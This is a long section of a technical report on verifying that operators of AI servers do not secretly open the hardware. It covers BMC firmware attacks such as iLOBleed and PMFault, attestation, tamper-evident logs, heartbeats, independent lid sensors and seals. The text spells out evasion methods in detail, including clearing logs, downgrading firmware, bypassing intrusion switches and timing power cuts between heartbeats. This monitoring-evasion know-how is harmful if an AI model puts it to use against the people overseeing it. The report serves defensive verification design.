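PMFault was a laboratory demonstration. Chen and Oswald believe the attack affects all of Supermicro's 11th-generation boards, and in 2022 the company told them it was looking into fixes. The 12th-generation board that Supermicro lent them already checked firmware signatures and blocked the voltage commands, so the attack failed on that board.

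### An implant that faked its own removal

Altered BMC firmware has appeared in real attacks. In December 2021, Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, reported finding malicious code, which it named iLOBleed, in the firmware of HPE's iLO controllers. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021), Amnpardaz had investigated several incidents in Iran since 2020, and nobody had established how the attackers first installed the code.

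SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* describes two ways an attacker could get into the controller, either through its own network port or from the host with administrator rights. Unplugging the management cable would therefore not have protected a server.

An administrator who suspects an implant would normally install fresh firmware over it. iLOBleed blocked the update but faked its success, in Amnpardaz's words "with all the right messages and logs". The controller's web page even showed the new version number. The attackers' one visible mistake was to keep the old login page, which HPE had since redesigned. *The iLOBleed Implant*, by the firmware security company Eclypsium, reproduces Amnpardaz's picture of a controller that displayed version 2.55 but still had the login page of version 2.30. Amnpardaz warned that the attackers could correct this later.

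The attackers used all this to wipe the servers' disks repeatedly, so that the data would disappear again after an administrator reinstalled the operating system. Amnpardaz considered this a mistake because destroying data makes discovery more likely. Someone who only wanted to keep a chassis opening out of the log would have no reason to do anything so noticeable.

HPE (2022) answered that the underlying flaw affects only iLO 4, not the newer iLO 5, and that it had issued a fix in 2017. But in the HPE Community forum thread *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), someone writing for Amnpardaz said the company had seen attacks on the firmware of fully updated servers, including the tenth generation (Gen10), which uses iLO 5, although it had found the lasting implant only in iLO 4. HP's servers accepted older firmware, so an attacker could reinstall a version that still had the flaw.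 Gen10 servers have a setting that blocks older firmware, but the owner has to turn it on.

HPE and Amnpardaz can both be right, because HPE was describing one flaw and Amnpardaz was describing the attacks it had seen. For a verifier, the setting that blocks old firmware matters more than the version number, because a server that accepts old firmware can be fully updated today and downgraded later. Under an agreement, the operator decides whether to turn that setting on.

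Eclypsium also searched the public internet for HPE's controllers and found 7,799, of which 7,448 were iLO 3 or iLO 4. The count shows that old controllers stay in use for a long time, but it is weak evidence about AI servers, because owners who leave a BMC open to the internet are probably more careless than a company with a new AI data center.

### A flaw that needed no login

MegaRAC is BMC firmware that AMI sells to server makers. Eclypsium names AMD, Arm, Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro among those that use it. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC's Redfish interface that let anyone who could reach the BMC over the network gain full administrator access without a username or password. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* gives its severity as 10.0, the highest possible score.

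In June, CISA (2025) added CVE-2024-54085 to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used, "based on evidence of active exploitation". It was the first BMC flaw in the catalog, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. US federal agencies had until 16 July, three weeks after the listing, to apply the maker's remedy or stop using the product (NIST, *CVE-2024-54085*). CISA didn't say in its notice what the attackers did with their access.

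An attacker with administrator access could have cleared the log, but doing so would have left the usual traces. Eclypsium, which sells tools to detect such attacks, also lists changes to the BMC's firmware among the possible effects, and those changes could remove the traces.

The flaw also makes it harder for a verifier to tell who altered a log. If a verifier finds a cleared log on a BMC with this flaw, the operator can blame unknown hackers. A hostile third party could also add false openings to an honest operator's log to damage an agreement it dislikes. An agreement could set its own deadline for security updates, perhaps the same three weeks, and hold the operator responsible for gaps in the log of any BMC not updated in time.

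### Three rounds of fixes at Supermicro

Supermicro's newer boards check signatures on BMC firmware, but for about a year researchers kept finding ways around the check. In January 2025 the company fixed three flaws that NVIDIA's security researchers had reported. One flaw let someone with administrator access to the BMC install altered firmware that still passed as genuine.

Ivanov (2025) reported in *Broken Trust* that he and his colleagues at Binarly, another firmware security company, had bypassed the fix. They also found a similar flaw in the X13SEM-F, a board that Supermicro's documents describe as having a root of trust, a component that the rest of the system relies on to check other components. Supermicro issued new fixes, but Ivanov (2026) reported in *Have you patched?* that Binarly had bypassed those too, and that the altered code ran on the X13SEM-F whether or not the root of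 trust was turned on.

In January 2026 Supermicro released a third round of fixes. Ivanov examined the new firmware for both boards and concluded that it fixes the problem and refuses the older, vulnerable versions. But he noted that Supermicro still signs firmware with the same keys, and that the new checks on the X13SEM-F run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, whereas the earlier ones ran in a protected area. An attacker who already has full control of that operating system might be able to bypass the new checks.

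Nobody is known to have used these flaws in an attack. CISA's assessments list exploitation of the September 2025 flaws as "none", according to the records in MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) and GCVE (2025). The flaws are awkward for an outsider to use. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* describes an attacker who tricks a BMC administrator into installing the altered firmware. An operator under suspicion does not need to trick the administrator, because it employs them.

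### What attackers have actually done to logs

The only falsified record that anyone observed in these cases comes from the iLOBleed case, where the firmware reported an upgrade that never happened and supplied matching details in several places. The evidence for it is one company's investigation of attacks in one country, although HPE did not dispute that the implant existed.

None of these reports describes a BMC that hid an open lid or removed an intrusion entry. The claim that a compromised BMC could do so is an inference from how BMCs work, but a strong one, because altered firmware that can fake a successful upgrade can also omit a 16-byte log entry, which is much less work. The attackers in Iran wanted to stay hidden and destroy data, and they probably had no interest in the lid record. That record would be the main target for an operator who had promised to keep a server closed but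 wanted to open it.

### Signed firmware and roots of trust

A server maker usually signs each firmware version with a private key, and the BMC checks the signature before it installs an update. PMFault reports that altered firmware could be installed on the X11 board because this check was missing.

A check at installation misses changes made by someone with physical access, who can write directly to the flash chip that holds the BMC's firmware. The server also has to check the firmware every time it starts, and the first check can't be part of the firmware that someone may have changed. It comes from a silicon root of trust, a small circuit or separate chip whose first instructions nobody can alter after manufacture. The root of trust checks the first stage of the BMC's firmware before that stage runs, the first stage checks the second, and so on until the whole system has started.

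HPE has built such a circuit into its controllers since iLO 5, and Dell has a comparable check in its iDRAC controllers. NVIDIA puts separate root-of-trust chips on some of its server boards to check the firmware of the BMC and other components. There are also two open designs. OpenTitan is a complete root-of-trust chip, which the non-profit lowRISC develops with Google and others. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started, is a block that a chipmaker can include in a larger processor.

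A root of trust would have made iLOBleed much harder to keep in place. Eclypsium notes that the affected eighth- and ninth-generation HPE servers had none. But a root of trust can be bypassed, or can cover only part of the firmware. *HPE iLO 5 security* (Gazet, Périgaud and Czarny, 2021) lists a 2018 flaw that bypassed the start-up check on iLO 5. Ivanov found that the BMC on Supermicro's X13SEM-F checked only the bootloader, the small program that starts the Linux kernel, and not the kernel itself. Most of the software that matters for an intrusion log runs after the bootloader. Two makers can therefore both advertise a root of trust but protect very different amounts of firmware.

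A verifier can check an open design for such gaps, which is difficult with a proprietary chip, but this doesn't show that the factory built the chip as designed. Under Cankaya's rule that each side distrusts any chip it did not make, an operator's OpenTitan chip would be no better than a proprietary one.

A firmware signature shows that the maker released a version, and it remains valid after researchers find a flaw in that version. Unless the BMC refuses downgrades, an attacker can therefore install old, genuine firmware with a known flaw.

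### What an attestation of the BMC proves

Attestation deals with old firmware better than a signature check does. Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues (2019), in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud*, explain the difference for customers who rent whole servers. A signature check shows whether a trusted party signed the firmware. Attestation identifies the exact firmware present, and the customer compares it with their own list of acceptable versions. A verifier whose list excluded every version with a known flaw would notice a downgrade that a signature check might allow.

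The Bolted system holds each newly assigned server in a separate network, called an airlock, until the server passes attestation. Attestation made preparing a server about 25% slower. Bolted focused on the host's firmware, and its designers noted in 2019 that there was no standard method for attesting network cards, accelerators and similar parts.

DMTF's Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) defines the messages one device uses to request another's identity and a signed list of its firmware. In many servers, the baseboard management controller (BMC) sends these requests, and accelerators and network cards reply. SPDM can also be used to check the BMC itself, but then the signing key must be stored where the BMC's firmware can't read it, such as in a separate root-of-trust chip.

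An attestation of the BMC would go roughly like this:

1. At the factory, the root of trust receives or creates a private key that should never leave it. The maker issues a certificate that vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the BMC starts, the root of trust computes a hash of the first stage of firmware, a short value that changes if any part of the firmware changes. Each stage does the same for the next one. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
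3. The verifier sends a new random number.
4. The root of trust signs the measurements together with that number and returns them.
5. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the number, and then compares the measurements with its list.

The random number stops the operator from saving a good answer and sending it again later. If everything matches, the verifier knows which firmware the BMC started with, provided the root of trust works as designed and its key has not leaked.

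The verifier still has to know which measurement to expect. Bolted used firmware that anyone can rebuild identically from the published source code, so a customer could read the code and compute the expected measurement independently. A verifier could do the same with OpenBMC if the server maker published its own changes. With closed firmware, the verifier would have to get the expected measurement from the maker and trust that the code behind it records an open lid correctly.

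A correct attestation gives no information about what happened before the BMC last started. Suppose the verifier checks a BMC on 10 January and again on 10 March. On 3 February the operator installs altered firmware, opens the server, deletes the log entry for the opening and restores the approved version. The March attestation is genuine, but the verifier can't tell from it that the firmware was altered in February. To detect such changes, the verifier would need an attestation after every restart and would have to investigate any period when the BMC didn't respond. Bolted can repeat its checks while a server is in use and raise an alarm when software changes, which would help if the BMC supported it.

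Attestation of the firmware loaded at start-up also does not show what has happened since. An intruder who used the AMI flaw to log in as an administrator could clear the log without changing any firmware, and every measurement would still match. A change made directly in the BMC's memory, as Pantsdown allowed, would also leave the start-up measurements unchanged. So would turning off intrusion logging, unless the maker chose to measure the settings as well.

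The answer to a verifier's attestation request could also come from the wrong machine, as in Chuang and colleagues' attack on NVIDIA's attestation. An operator might try the same with a spare board. A verifier could record each root of trust's public key at the first inspection and link it to a particular server, but the link would hold only as long as nobody moved the board.

Even if none of this goes wrong, approved firmware can only log the signals it receives. If someone has bypassed the intrusion switch, it will log no intrusion, and it will clear the log for any authorized user. An attestation would be valid in both cases.

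### An outside hacker and the operator

Makers designed these defenses mainly against outsiders, and the difference is large enough to set out item by item.

| What an attacker would need | Outside hacker | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| A login that can clear the log | Has to steal one or find a flaw like AMI's | Has one already |
| Full control of the host | Has to break in, or rent the whole server | Has it already |
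| Permission to install old firmware | Depends on a setting the owner controls | Controls the setting |
| The flash chip with the BMC's firmware | Normally out of reach | Can reach it during any repair |
| The wires of the intrusion switch | Normally out of reach | Can reach them during any repair |
| The maker's signing key | Out of reach unless it leaks | Same |

The firmware is most exposed to physical access at its flash chip. Chen and Oswald used an inexpensive programming device to read the chip on their X11 board and study the firmware. An operator could also write to such a chip, which would bypass any check made at installation. On a board like the X13SEM-F, where the start-up check covered only the bootloader, altered code in the later stages would presumably run. Someone would have to open the server to reach the chip, which should trigger the intrusion switch. But if the record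 of that opening is stored on the BMC, the new firmware can remove it.

Some protections against insiders also assume that the company itself is honest. Bolted trusts the cloud provider to physically secure its data center and to divide responsibilities so that no single employee can both replace the firmware and change the published list of good measurements. This protects against one dishonest technician, but a company that decides to cheat can tell one employee to replace the firmware and another to change the list.

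The signing key is the only item in the table that neither the hacker nor the operator has, so signatures and roots of trust are more useful to a verifier than passwords or network barriers. A well-built root of trust would stop an operator from running altered firmware even if the operator could rewrite the flash chip directly. This assumes that the maker is independent of the operator. Some large AI companies design their own servers and may control the firmware keys, and a government could order a maker in its country to sign a special version. A verifier would need to know who holds the keys, and would want an attestation that compares the firmware with a version the verifier has examined.

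An operator who wanted to hide that the chassis was opened would probably leave the firmware alone, because clearing the log with a valid password or bypassing the switch is easier than defeating a root of trust. Attestation helps against clearing but not against the bypass. If it shows that approved firmware is running, the verifier has better reason to believe the BMC's report of when the log was last erased.

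## Can a log be protected from the machine that writes it?

A verifier who can't be sure what firmware a BMC runs can still limit how much evidence malicious firmware can conceal. Most of the methods come from ordinary computer security, where administrators worry that a hacker will take over a server and erase the traces.

For a log of lid openings to be good evidence, past entries must stay as the BMC wrote them, the verifier must notice if entries are missing, and new entries must be true when the BMC writes them. The available techniques differ in which of these requirements they meet.

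| Technique | Past entries stay unchanged | Missing entries get noticed | New entries are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send each event at once to a machine the verifier controls | Yes, once the copy arrives | Only if messages are numbered or regular | No |
| Send signed status messages at fixed intervals | Yes, if each message includes a hash of the log | Yes, after a delay | No |
| Link entries with hashes and changing keys | Yes, for entries written before the BMC was compromised | Inside the log, but not at its end | No |
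| Keep a count in a security chip | No | Yes, if someone restores an older copy | No |
| Use a separate sensor with its own key | Yes, while its key is safe | Yes, with regular messages | Protects against a dishonest BMC, but not against a bypassed switch |

### Sending each event away at once

The BMC can send every event immediately to a collector, a machine that receives and stores log messages. An administrator who later clears the SEL then destroys only one of two copies. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) presents a way to protect logs with cryptography, but notes that it is unnecessary when a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine is always available. The paper mentions that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer so that an attacker who took over the computer couldn't erase the record. Intrusion events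 suit immediate forwarding because they are rare and each entry is only 16 bytes.

Many BMCs can already send events this way. A Redfish client creates a subscription that specifies which events the BMC should send and where. DMTF's *EventDestination.v1_17_0* lists the available delivery methods, including Redfish's own web messages, email and several versions of syslog, a common format for sending log messages over a network. Plain syslog over UDP has no acknowledgments, so neither side can detect when the network drops a message, and a verifier would do better with a method that confirms delivery.

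Under one retry policy, the BMC deletes the subscription after a set number of failed deliveries. Bae's *Add Persistent Heartbeat subscription properties* shows that OpenBMC uses this policy by default. An operator could therefore block the collector's address until the BMC deleted the subscription, and the cause would look like an ordinary network fault. Redfish also has a policy that lets the BMC retry forever, and a subscription can list backup addresses.

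An administrator can also suspend a subscription, and the request to resume it can set a maximum age for the waiting events. If the maximum is zero, the BMC sends none of them. Subscriptions can also filter by severity, and one limited to warnings and critical events could miss every chassis opening on a server like NetApp's.

Even a well-configured subscription may send events to the wrong machine. Under DMTF's standard, the BMC doesn't have to check the collector's certificate unless the client requests it. Without that check, an operator could redirect the events to a machine that accepts and discards them. OpenBMC's code turns the check on by default.

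The operator administers the BMC and can delete the subscription. OpenBMC's *Design document for redfish EventService* requires the BMC to log every time someone adds, changes or deletes a subscription, which helps if that log entry reaches the verifier. But the operator also owns the network and can block the messages. The collector would then receive nothing, just as it would from a server that nobody had opened.

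### Making silence an event

A heartbeat is a message that a machine sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. If the verifier expects one every ten minutes, a missing message is a reason to investigate.

Redfish includes heartbeats, sent at intervals from one minute to 65,535 minutes (about 45 days), but they weren't designed as evidence. DMTF's *Heartbeat Event Message Registry* (2026) has three fixed texts, for a service that is working, has started or is shutting down, with no room for a sensor reading. Each message in a sample from OpenBMC's *Implement Subscription Heartbeat Logic* contains the time and the same event ID, but no signature or message number. While a BMC was off, another machine could send identical text. Redfish lets the BMC identify itself to the collector with a certificate, which would prevent this unless the operator had copied the matching private key.

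A heartbeat meant as evidence would need a signature, a message number, the lid's current state and a record of whether the lid had been off since the previous message. It should also include a hash of the log so far. If an operator unplugs only the BMC's network cable, opens the server and reconnects the cable before the next message is due, the BMC still logs the opening and the next heartbeat reveals it.

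Cutting the power is harder to detect. Take OpenBMC's default interval of ten minutes, and suppose that the BMC needs two minutes to restart after the power returns. The operator unplugs the server just after the 02:00 heartbeat. To send the 02:10 heartbeat on time, the power must be back by 02:08, so the server can be off for eight minutes. The general formula is

longest unnoticed power cut = (m + 1) × H − b,

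where H is the interval, b is the restart time and m is the number of missed messages that the verifier tolerates. In the table below, the operator also needs two minutes to unplug the server, remove the lid and reverse both steps. The opening itself takes either three or 15 minutes, the two published estimates for TEE.fail.

| Interval | Missed messages tolerated | Longest unnoticed power cut | Three minutes with the lid off | 15 minutes with the lid off |
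|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | None | 8 minutes | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| 10 minutes | One | 18 minutes | Fits | Fits |
| 1 minute | None | None | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| 1 minute | Two | 1 minute | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

The one-minute interval gives the verifier more false alarms to handle, although it otherwise looks clearly better. A thousand servers sending one heartbeat a minute produce 1.44 million messages a day. If the network loses one in 100,000, about 14 servers a day will appear to have stopped sending. Tolerating a single missed message would remove nearly all of these alarms if the losses were independent, but a failed network switch would cut off many servers at once.

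OpenBMC may already make the power cut easier to spot. Its code appears to start a new ten-minute interval after a restart, so a server unplugged at 02:00 for five minutes would send its next heartbeat at about 02:17, seven minutes late. An operator who could change the firmware could remove this delay.

A restart count is a more dependable remedy. If each heartbeat includes the number of times the BMC has started, a change from 12 to 13 reveals the power cut even when no message is late. The verifier still has to find out why the power was off, but short intervals between heartbeats matter much less. The count must come from hardware that the BMC's firmware can't reset.

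An operator who controls the BMC might get it to sign the next ten heartbeats in advance, then send them from another machine while the server is off. The verifier can prevent this by sending a new random number to be signed in each heartbeat, as in attestation. Otherwise, the signing chip must have its own clock and sign only the current time.

### Hash chains

Heartbeats show that a machine is running, but they don't stop anyone from editing the log between messages. For that, a designer can link the entries with hashes. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, leaving out the encryption for now, the machine computes three values for each entry:

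Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, Dⱼ)

Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ)

Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

Dⱼ is the text of entry j, and H is the hash function. Yⱼ is the chain value, which depends on that entry and every entry before it. Zⱼ is a tag, a checksum computed with the secret key Aⱼ. After writing the entry, the machine hashes Aⱼ to make the next key and permanently deletes Aⱼ.

The example below uses a toy hash that can be checked with a calculator. For each log entry, the hash multiplies the previous chain value by 7, adds the entry's time written as a number (02:10 becomes 210), and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts at 0. A technician opens a server at 02:10 and closes it 25 minutes later. An administrator later changes the opening time to 02:30, so the server appears to have been open for only five minutes.

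| Entry | Event | Original chain value | Chain value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01:50, host shut down | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 02:10, lid opened | 260 | 280 |
| 3 | 02:35, lid closed | 055 | 195 |
| 4 | 02:50, host started | 635 | 615 |

For entry 2, the original calculation is 7 × 150 + 210 = 1,260, which leaves 260. With the false time it is 1,280, which leaves 280, and each later value changes too. If the heartbeat at 03:00 included the chain value 635, the verifier can reject a log that ends in 615. The toy hash is easy to cheat because changing entry 3 as well could restore the final value to 635. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with a real hash function.

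If no heartbeat left the server before the change, the administrator could replace all the chain values as well as the entry, but couldn't produce valid tags for the altered log. That would require the keys A₂, A₃ and A₄. After entry 4 the machine holds only A₅, and a hash can't be run backwards to recover the earlier keys. The verifier, who kept a copy of A₁, can compute all the later keys and see that the tag on entry 2 doesn't match. Cryptographers call this property forward security, meaning that someone who takes over the machine can't forge the entries it wrote earlier.

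Schneier and Kelsey point out that an attacker who takes over the machine before it has replaced the current key can still change the entry it has just written.

Cryptography can't prevent deletion either. An administrator can erase entries 2 to 4 and leave a valid log that ends at entry 1. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme guarantees only that the trusted machine will detect the deletion when it next communicates with the logging machine, because whoever took over the logging machine can't produce a valid new entry 2 to continue the log. An operator could still claim that nothing had happened since entry 1, so the verifier needs the number of entries from another source, such as a heartbeat.

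#### Who should hold the keys

Anyone who can check a log protected by Schneier and Kelsey's tags can also forge it, because the verifier's copy of A₁ gives access to every later key. This might not matter when a bank is checking its own cash machines, but if rival governments used the scheme, an operator accused of opening a server could claim that the verifier had forged the entry.

Yavuz, Ning and Reiter point out that logs built on shared keys aren't publicly verifiable, so they don't suit uses such as public financial audits. The BMC can instead add a digital signature with a private key, which anyone can check with the public key. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces an email in which Kelsey says that Jason Holt extended the design in this way and made such logs "far more practical". Yavuz and colleagues warn that signature-based logs require heavy computation,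 but that would hardly matter for a few lid events a year.

#### Restored copies and counters

Schneier and Kelsey assume that the machine can permanently delete its old keys. But a BMC must keep the current key in storage that survives a restart, and an operator may be able to copy that storage.

Suppose the operator copies it at 01:55, after entry 1, and restores the copy at 03:00. The log again ends at entry 1 and the BMC again holds key A₂, so the BMC can write a new entry 2 with a valid tag. Nothing in the log shows that four entries once existed. The battery-removal token has the same weakness.

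A counter in a security chip can expose the restored copy. Many servers have a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that stores keys and can keep counters that only go up. If the BMC must raise the counter before writing each entry, the chip will show 4 while the restored log has one entry. The chip can sign its count, so the operator can't report a lower one. A TPM also counts its own resets, which could provide the restart count for heartbeats. On most servers, however, the TPM is connected to the host, so it resets when the host restarts, which may not be when the BMC does. A root-of-trust chip that serves the BMC would be a better place for the counter.

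A counter also has to be tied to a specific log. If an operator moved the BMC's storage to a board with another chip, the count would be different, but the signing key would also differ from the one the verifier recorded at the first inspection.

#### Checking one entry without reading the rest

A simple hash chain has to be checked from the beginning. This is easy for one server, because the 215-entry log in the IPMI specification's example takes up only 3,440 bytes. A collector for a whole data center stores far more. Ten thousand servers each sending a heartbeat every minute would produce 80 million messages in less than six days.

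In 2009, Crosby and Wallach described a faster method in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. The logging machine hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one top hash is left. In the four-entry example, it combines the hashes of entries 1 and 2, combines those of 3 and 4, and then combines the two results. To show that entry 2 is in the log, the machine needs to provide that entry, the hash of entry 1, and the combined hash of 3 and 4. The verifier uses these to compute the top hash and compares it with the one the machine signed earlier. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach put the proof at 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for an ordinary chain.

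The machine can also prove that the log it signed in March contains every entry from January, unchanged and in the same order. A dishonest operator might keep two versions of the log and show each to a different inspector. Each version would be internally consistent, so to catch this the inspectors have to compare the signed top hashes they received, or the operator has to publish them. Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering can't be detected if nobody examines the log.

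Schneier and Kelsey also suggest having machines regularly record each other's latest chain values. To rewrite one server's log, an attacker would then have to rewrite the logs of its neighbors too. This works well against a hacker who has broken into one BMC. But an operator administers all of them and could rewrite every log, so some of the linked machines would have to belong to the verifier.

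### A valid signature on a false reading

Suppose the operator in the four-entry example installs altered firmware at 02:00 instead of editing the log afterwards. The original firmware wrote entry 1, and the tag still protects that entry. When the lid comes off at 02:10, the altered firmware writes "fan fault" and computes a correct chain value and tag, so the log passes every check. Schneier and Kelsey write that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker has gained control. Kelsey repeated in his email that such logs only work "if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

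Forward security is more limited when the operator is the suspect, because it assumes a period of honest operation before the compromise. That assumption is reasonable if the danger is a future hacker, but an operator could install altered firmware on the first day, or keep every key from A₁ onwards, leaving no honest period to protect. Attesting the BMC's firmware at each start reduces this risk, within the limits of attestation.

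Crosby and Wallach treat the logging machine as untrusted from the start. But they still trust the machines that send it events to report them correctly, and acknowledge that a malicious one "could insert garbage". In an ordinary server, the BMC both reads the lid switch and keeps the log, so their method would protect old events from later changes but couldn't ensure that the BMC recorded them accurately in the first place.

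An attacker can also make the log false without altering the firmware, by holding the intrusion switch closed while the lid is off. The BMC then reports every minute that the lid is closed, with valid signatures, message numbers in order and an unbroken chain.

### A sensor with its own key

A verifier could avoid relying on the BMC by installing a separate sensor in each server. It would have its own switch or light detector, a small processor, a clock, a battery and a private key that the operator never receives. The battery would let the sensor record any opening while the server was unplugged, and the sensor would report it once a connection returned.

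The 220 milliamp-hour coin cell described earlier could supply an average of 25 microamps for a year, enough for a processor that sleeps until the lid moves. An ordinary clock crystal, accurate to about 20 parts per million, could drift by roughly ten minutes a year, so the verifier's collector should correct the processor's clock whenever they communicate.

Protecting the key is harder because the sensor sits in the operator's building. An operator who extracted a lid sensor's key could have another device sign "closed" indefinitely. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) raise the same objection to systems that check where AI chips are using keys stored on the chips, since someone with physical access may be able to extract them. They propose recognizing each chip by its physical characteristics and report up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

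One answer is to erase the signing key when someone attacks the sensor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design called flexHEG, in which an attempt to tamper with the enclosure wipes the private key that the chip uses to sign its claims. The detection and erasure circuits are separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely. A lid sensor needs the same separation. Otherwise, a hacker could erase the keys in thousands of servers and make it look as though the operator had attacked every sensor.

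Erasing the key at every lid opening would be impractical at a site with daily repairs, because the verifier would have to install a new key each time. The sensor could instead record lid openings and erase its key only if someone opened the sensor itself.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a way to avoid storing a key. Small manufacturing differences make each enclosure unique, and the device can derive a key by measuring them. If someone drills through the enclosure, the measurements change and the device can no longer derive the key. This works without a battery, and once the device is running, the same circuits can detect tampering and erase the key. The report also suggests using several detectors that check and trigger one another, so an attacker has to defeat all of them.

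#### Cost and existing products

Cankaya's cost target is ideally below 1% of the hardware's price, or $2,500 for a $250,000 server. The parts of a simple sensor would probably cost tens of dollars in large quantities. If two people, one from each side, spent 15 minutes installing each sensor, labor at $100 an hour would add $50 a server. These are rough assumptions, but the total could be ten times higher and still meet the target. Designing a sensor that both sides accept, testing it against skilled attackers and inspecting it regularly would probably cost more than making it.

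Some products already contain most of the necessary parts. Geerling tested an early version of a small secure computer from Zymbit and found four pressure-sensitive tamper switches, a coin-cell battery and a connector for a tamper circuit around an external enclosure. That circuit could perhaps run around a server's case. Commercial hardware security modules, which banks and others use to guard cryptographic keys, erase the keys when they detect tampering.

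In some of its data centers, Google fits racks with secure enclosures that can raise an alarm when someone interferes with them. The alarm goes to Google's own security staff, so it protects the operator. It would have to go to a second recipient as well to help a verifier.

Cankaya proposes that verifiers install sensors to listen for suspicious radio or sound from the servers, and flexHEG would enclose the accelerators. None of these proposals or the products above provides a finished lid sensor for AI servers that uses its own key to report to an outside party. The lid switch is the easiest part to buy, but it is hard to make a sensor that the operator can't imitate or quietly replace.

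### Keeping the operator's data private

An operator has good reasons to refuse an outside connection to its management network, which security agencies advise it to isolate. The logs are also commercially sensitive, because they can show how often a company's hardware fails, when its machines are idle and when administrators log in. A Redfish subscription can also make the BMC include its full description of the component that an event concerns.

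Sending less data is part of the answer. A subscription can be limited to particular messages or components, so the BMC could report chassis openings and nothing about fans or logins. Cankaya's radio and sound sensors would send only an alarm when they detect a violation. An alarm alone is not enough for a lid sensor, because a dead sensor would look the same as a closed server. Adding a regular "closed" message would fix this and reveal almost nothing except whether the server has power.

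A separate sensor would also reduce the objection, since it needs no connection to the management network at all.

#### One-way links

If the operator fears that an outside connection could let an attacker in, the data can travel over a one-way link. An optical fiber with a transmitter at the operator's end and a receiver at the verifier's end cannot physically carry a command back. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that uses similar components to monitor all traffic into and out of a data center. A passive splitter gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, and an optical isolator stops the operator from interfering with the verifier's side. Both sides can record when each message arrives.

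The verifier can't reply over a one-way link. Ordinary Redfish subscriptions need a reply to each message, so a relay on the operator's side would have to receive the events and pass them on. The verifier also can't send random numbers to check that a heartbeat is fresh, so it must depend on a clock inside the signing chip. It can't request a lost message again, though the sensor could send each message several times.

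#### Hashes in place of records

The operator can also keep the log and send only hashes of it. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the verifier receives hashes of the traffic while the operator stores the original data. The verifier can later demand a sample of that data, which goes to a secure facility for checking, and use the hashes to tell whether the operator has changed it. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The same method would be much simpler for an intrusion log, because a day's entries might fit in a few hundred bytes.

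The verifier could guess entries this short from their hashes, which isn't a problem with large files. A day has 86,400 seconds, and IPMI defines seven kinds of physical security event. If an entry contained only the time and the kind of event, a computer could hash all 604,800 possibilities in less than a second and find the match. The operator therefore has to add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it, and reveal that number only if the verifier demands the entry. Schneier and Kelsey's full scheme instead encrypts each entry before adding it to the chain, with a key that depends on the type of entry. An inspector can then receive the keys for intrusion events without being able to read the rest.

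If the verifier received only hashes, it would not learn of a lid opening until it demanded the log entry, perhaps weeks later, when the technician's account would be harder to check. It seems better to send the lid's state in readable form and everything else as hashes.

The operator may still worry about hidden messages, especially if the verifier built the sensor. A signature looks random to anyone without the private key, so a sensor could be designed to hide information in it. With one 64-byte signature a minute, the sensor could leak at most about 92 kilobytes a day, and a gigabyte would take almost 30 years. That is far too slow to steal a large AI model, but a 32-byte encryption key would fit in a single message. The operator should therefore make sure the sensor can detect the lid and nothing else inside the server.

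## What do seals and locks on the case add?

Verifiers can already buy numbered seals, whereas a lid sensor that has its own key and reports to a verifier is still an unfinished design. A paper or plastic seal also has no firmware to alter or log to clear. Its weakness is that someone has to travel to the server to inspect it and be able to recognize a good forgery.

### What servers come with and what buyers can add

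Many rack servers have a bezel, a panel that clips over the front and locks with a key. It keeps passers-by away from the drives and the power button, but it doesn't protect the lid, which a technician reaches by sliding the server forward. Makers often supply the same key with many units. Some cases, mostly towers, have a metal loop at the back for a padlock that stops the cover from sliding off. Data centers usually lock the cabinet doors as well.

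The operator holds the keys to all of these. A verifier could add its own padlock, or the two sides could each fit one so that neither could open the case alone. But a lock usually looks the same after someone has picked it or opened it with a copied key, so it delays a skilled opponent more than it provides evidence of tampering.

Warranty labels are stickers that a manufacturer puts over a screw or seam to show whether a customer has opened the case. Many have no unique number, so someone with a spare label can replace a torn one. Adhesive seals with printed serial numbers are better suited to verification. When someone peels one off, its film splits or shows a word such as "VOID".

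FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules (the hardware and software that hold keys and encrypt data), includes requirements for seals. At Level 2 of four, physical access to the module must leave visible evidence. If the case has a door or removable cover, the maker must protect it with either a pick-resistant lock or tamper-evident seals. Seals must be individually identifiable only from Level 3, where opening a cover must also make the module erase its keys.

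A Level 2 certificate gives a verifier less assurance than it may seem to, because an unnumbered seal can satisfy the requirement. The maker's instructions also typically make the module's own administrator responsible for applying the seals, inspecting them and guarding the spares, so under an AI agreement the party under suspicion would hold the unused seals. And most certified modules are products such as key-storage machines, network appliances and encryption software, not whole AI servers.

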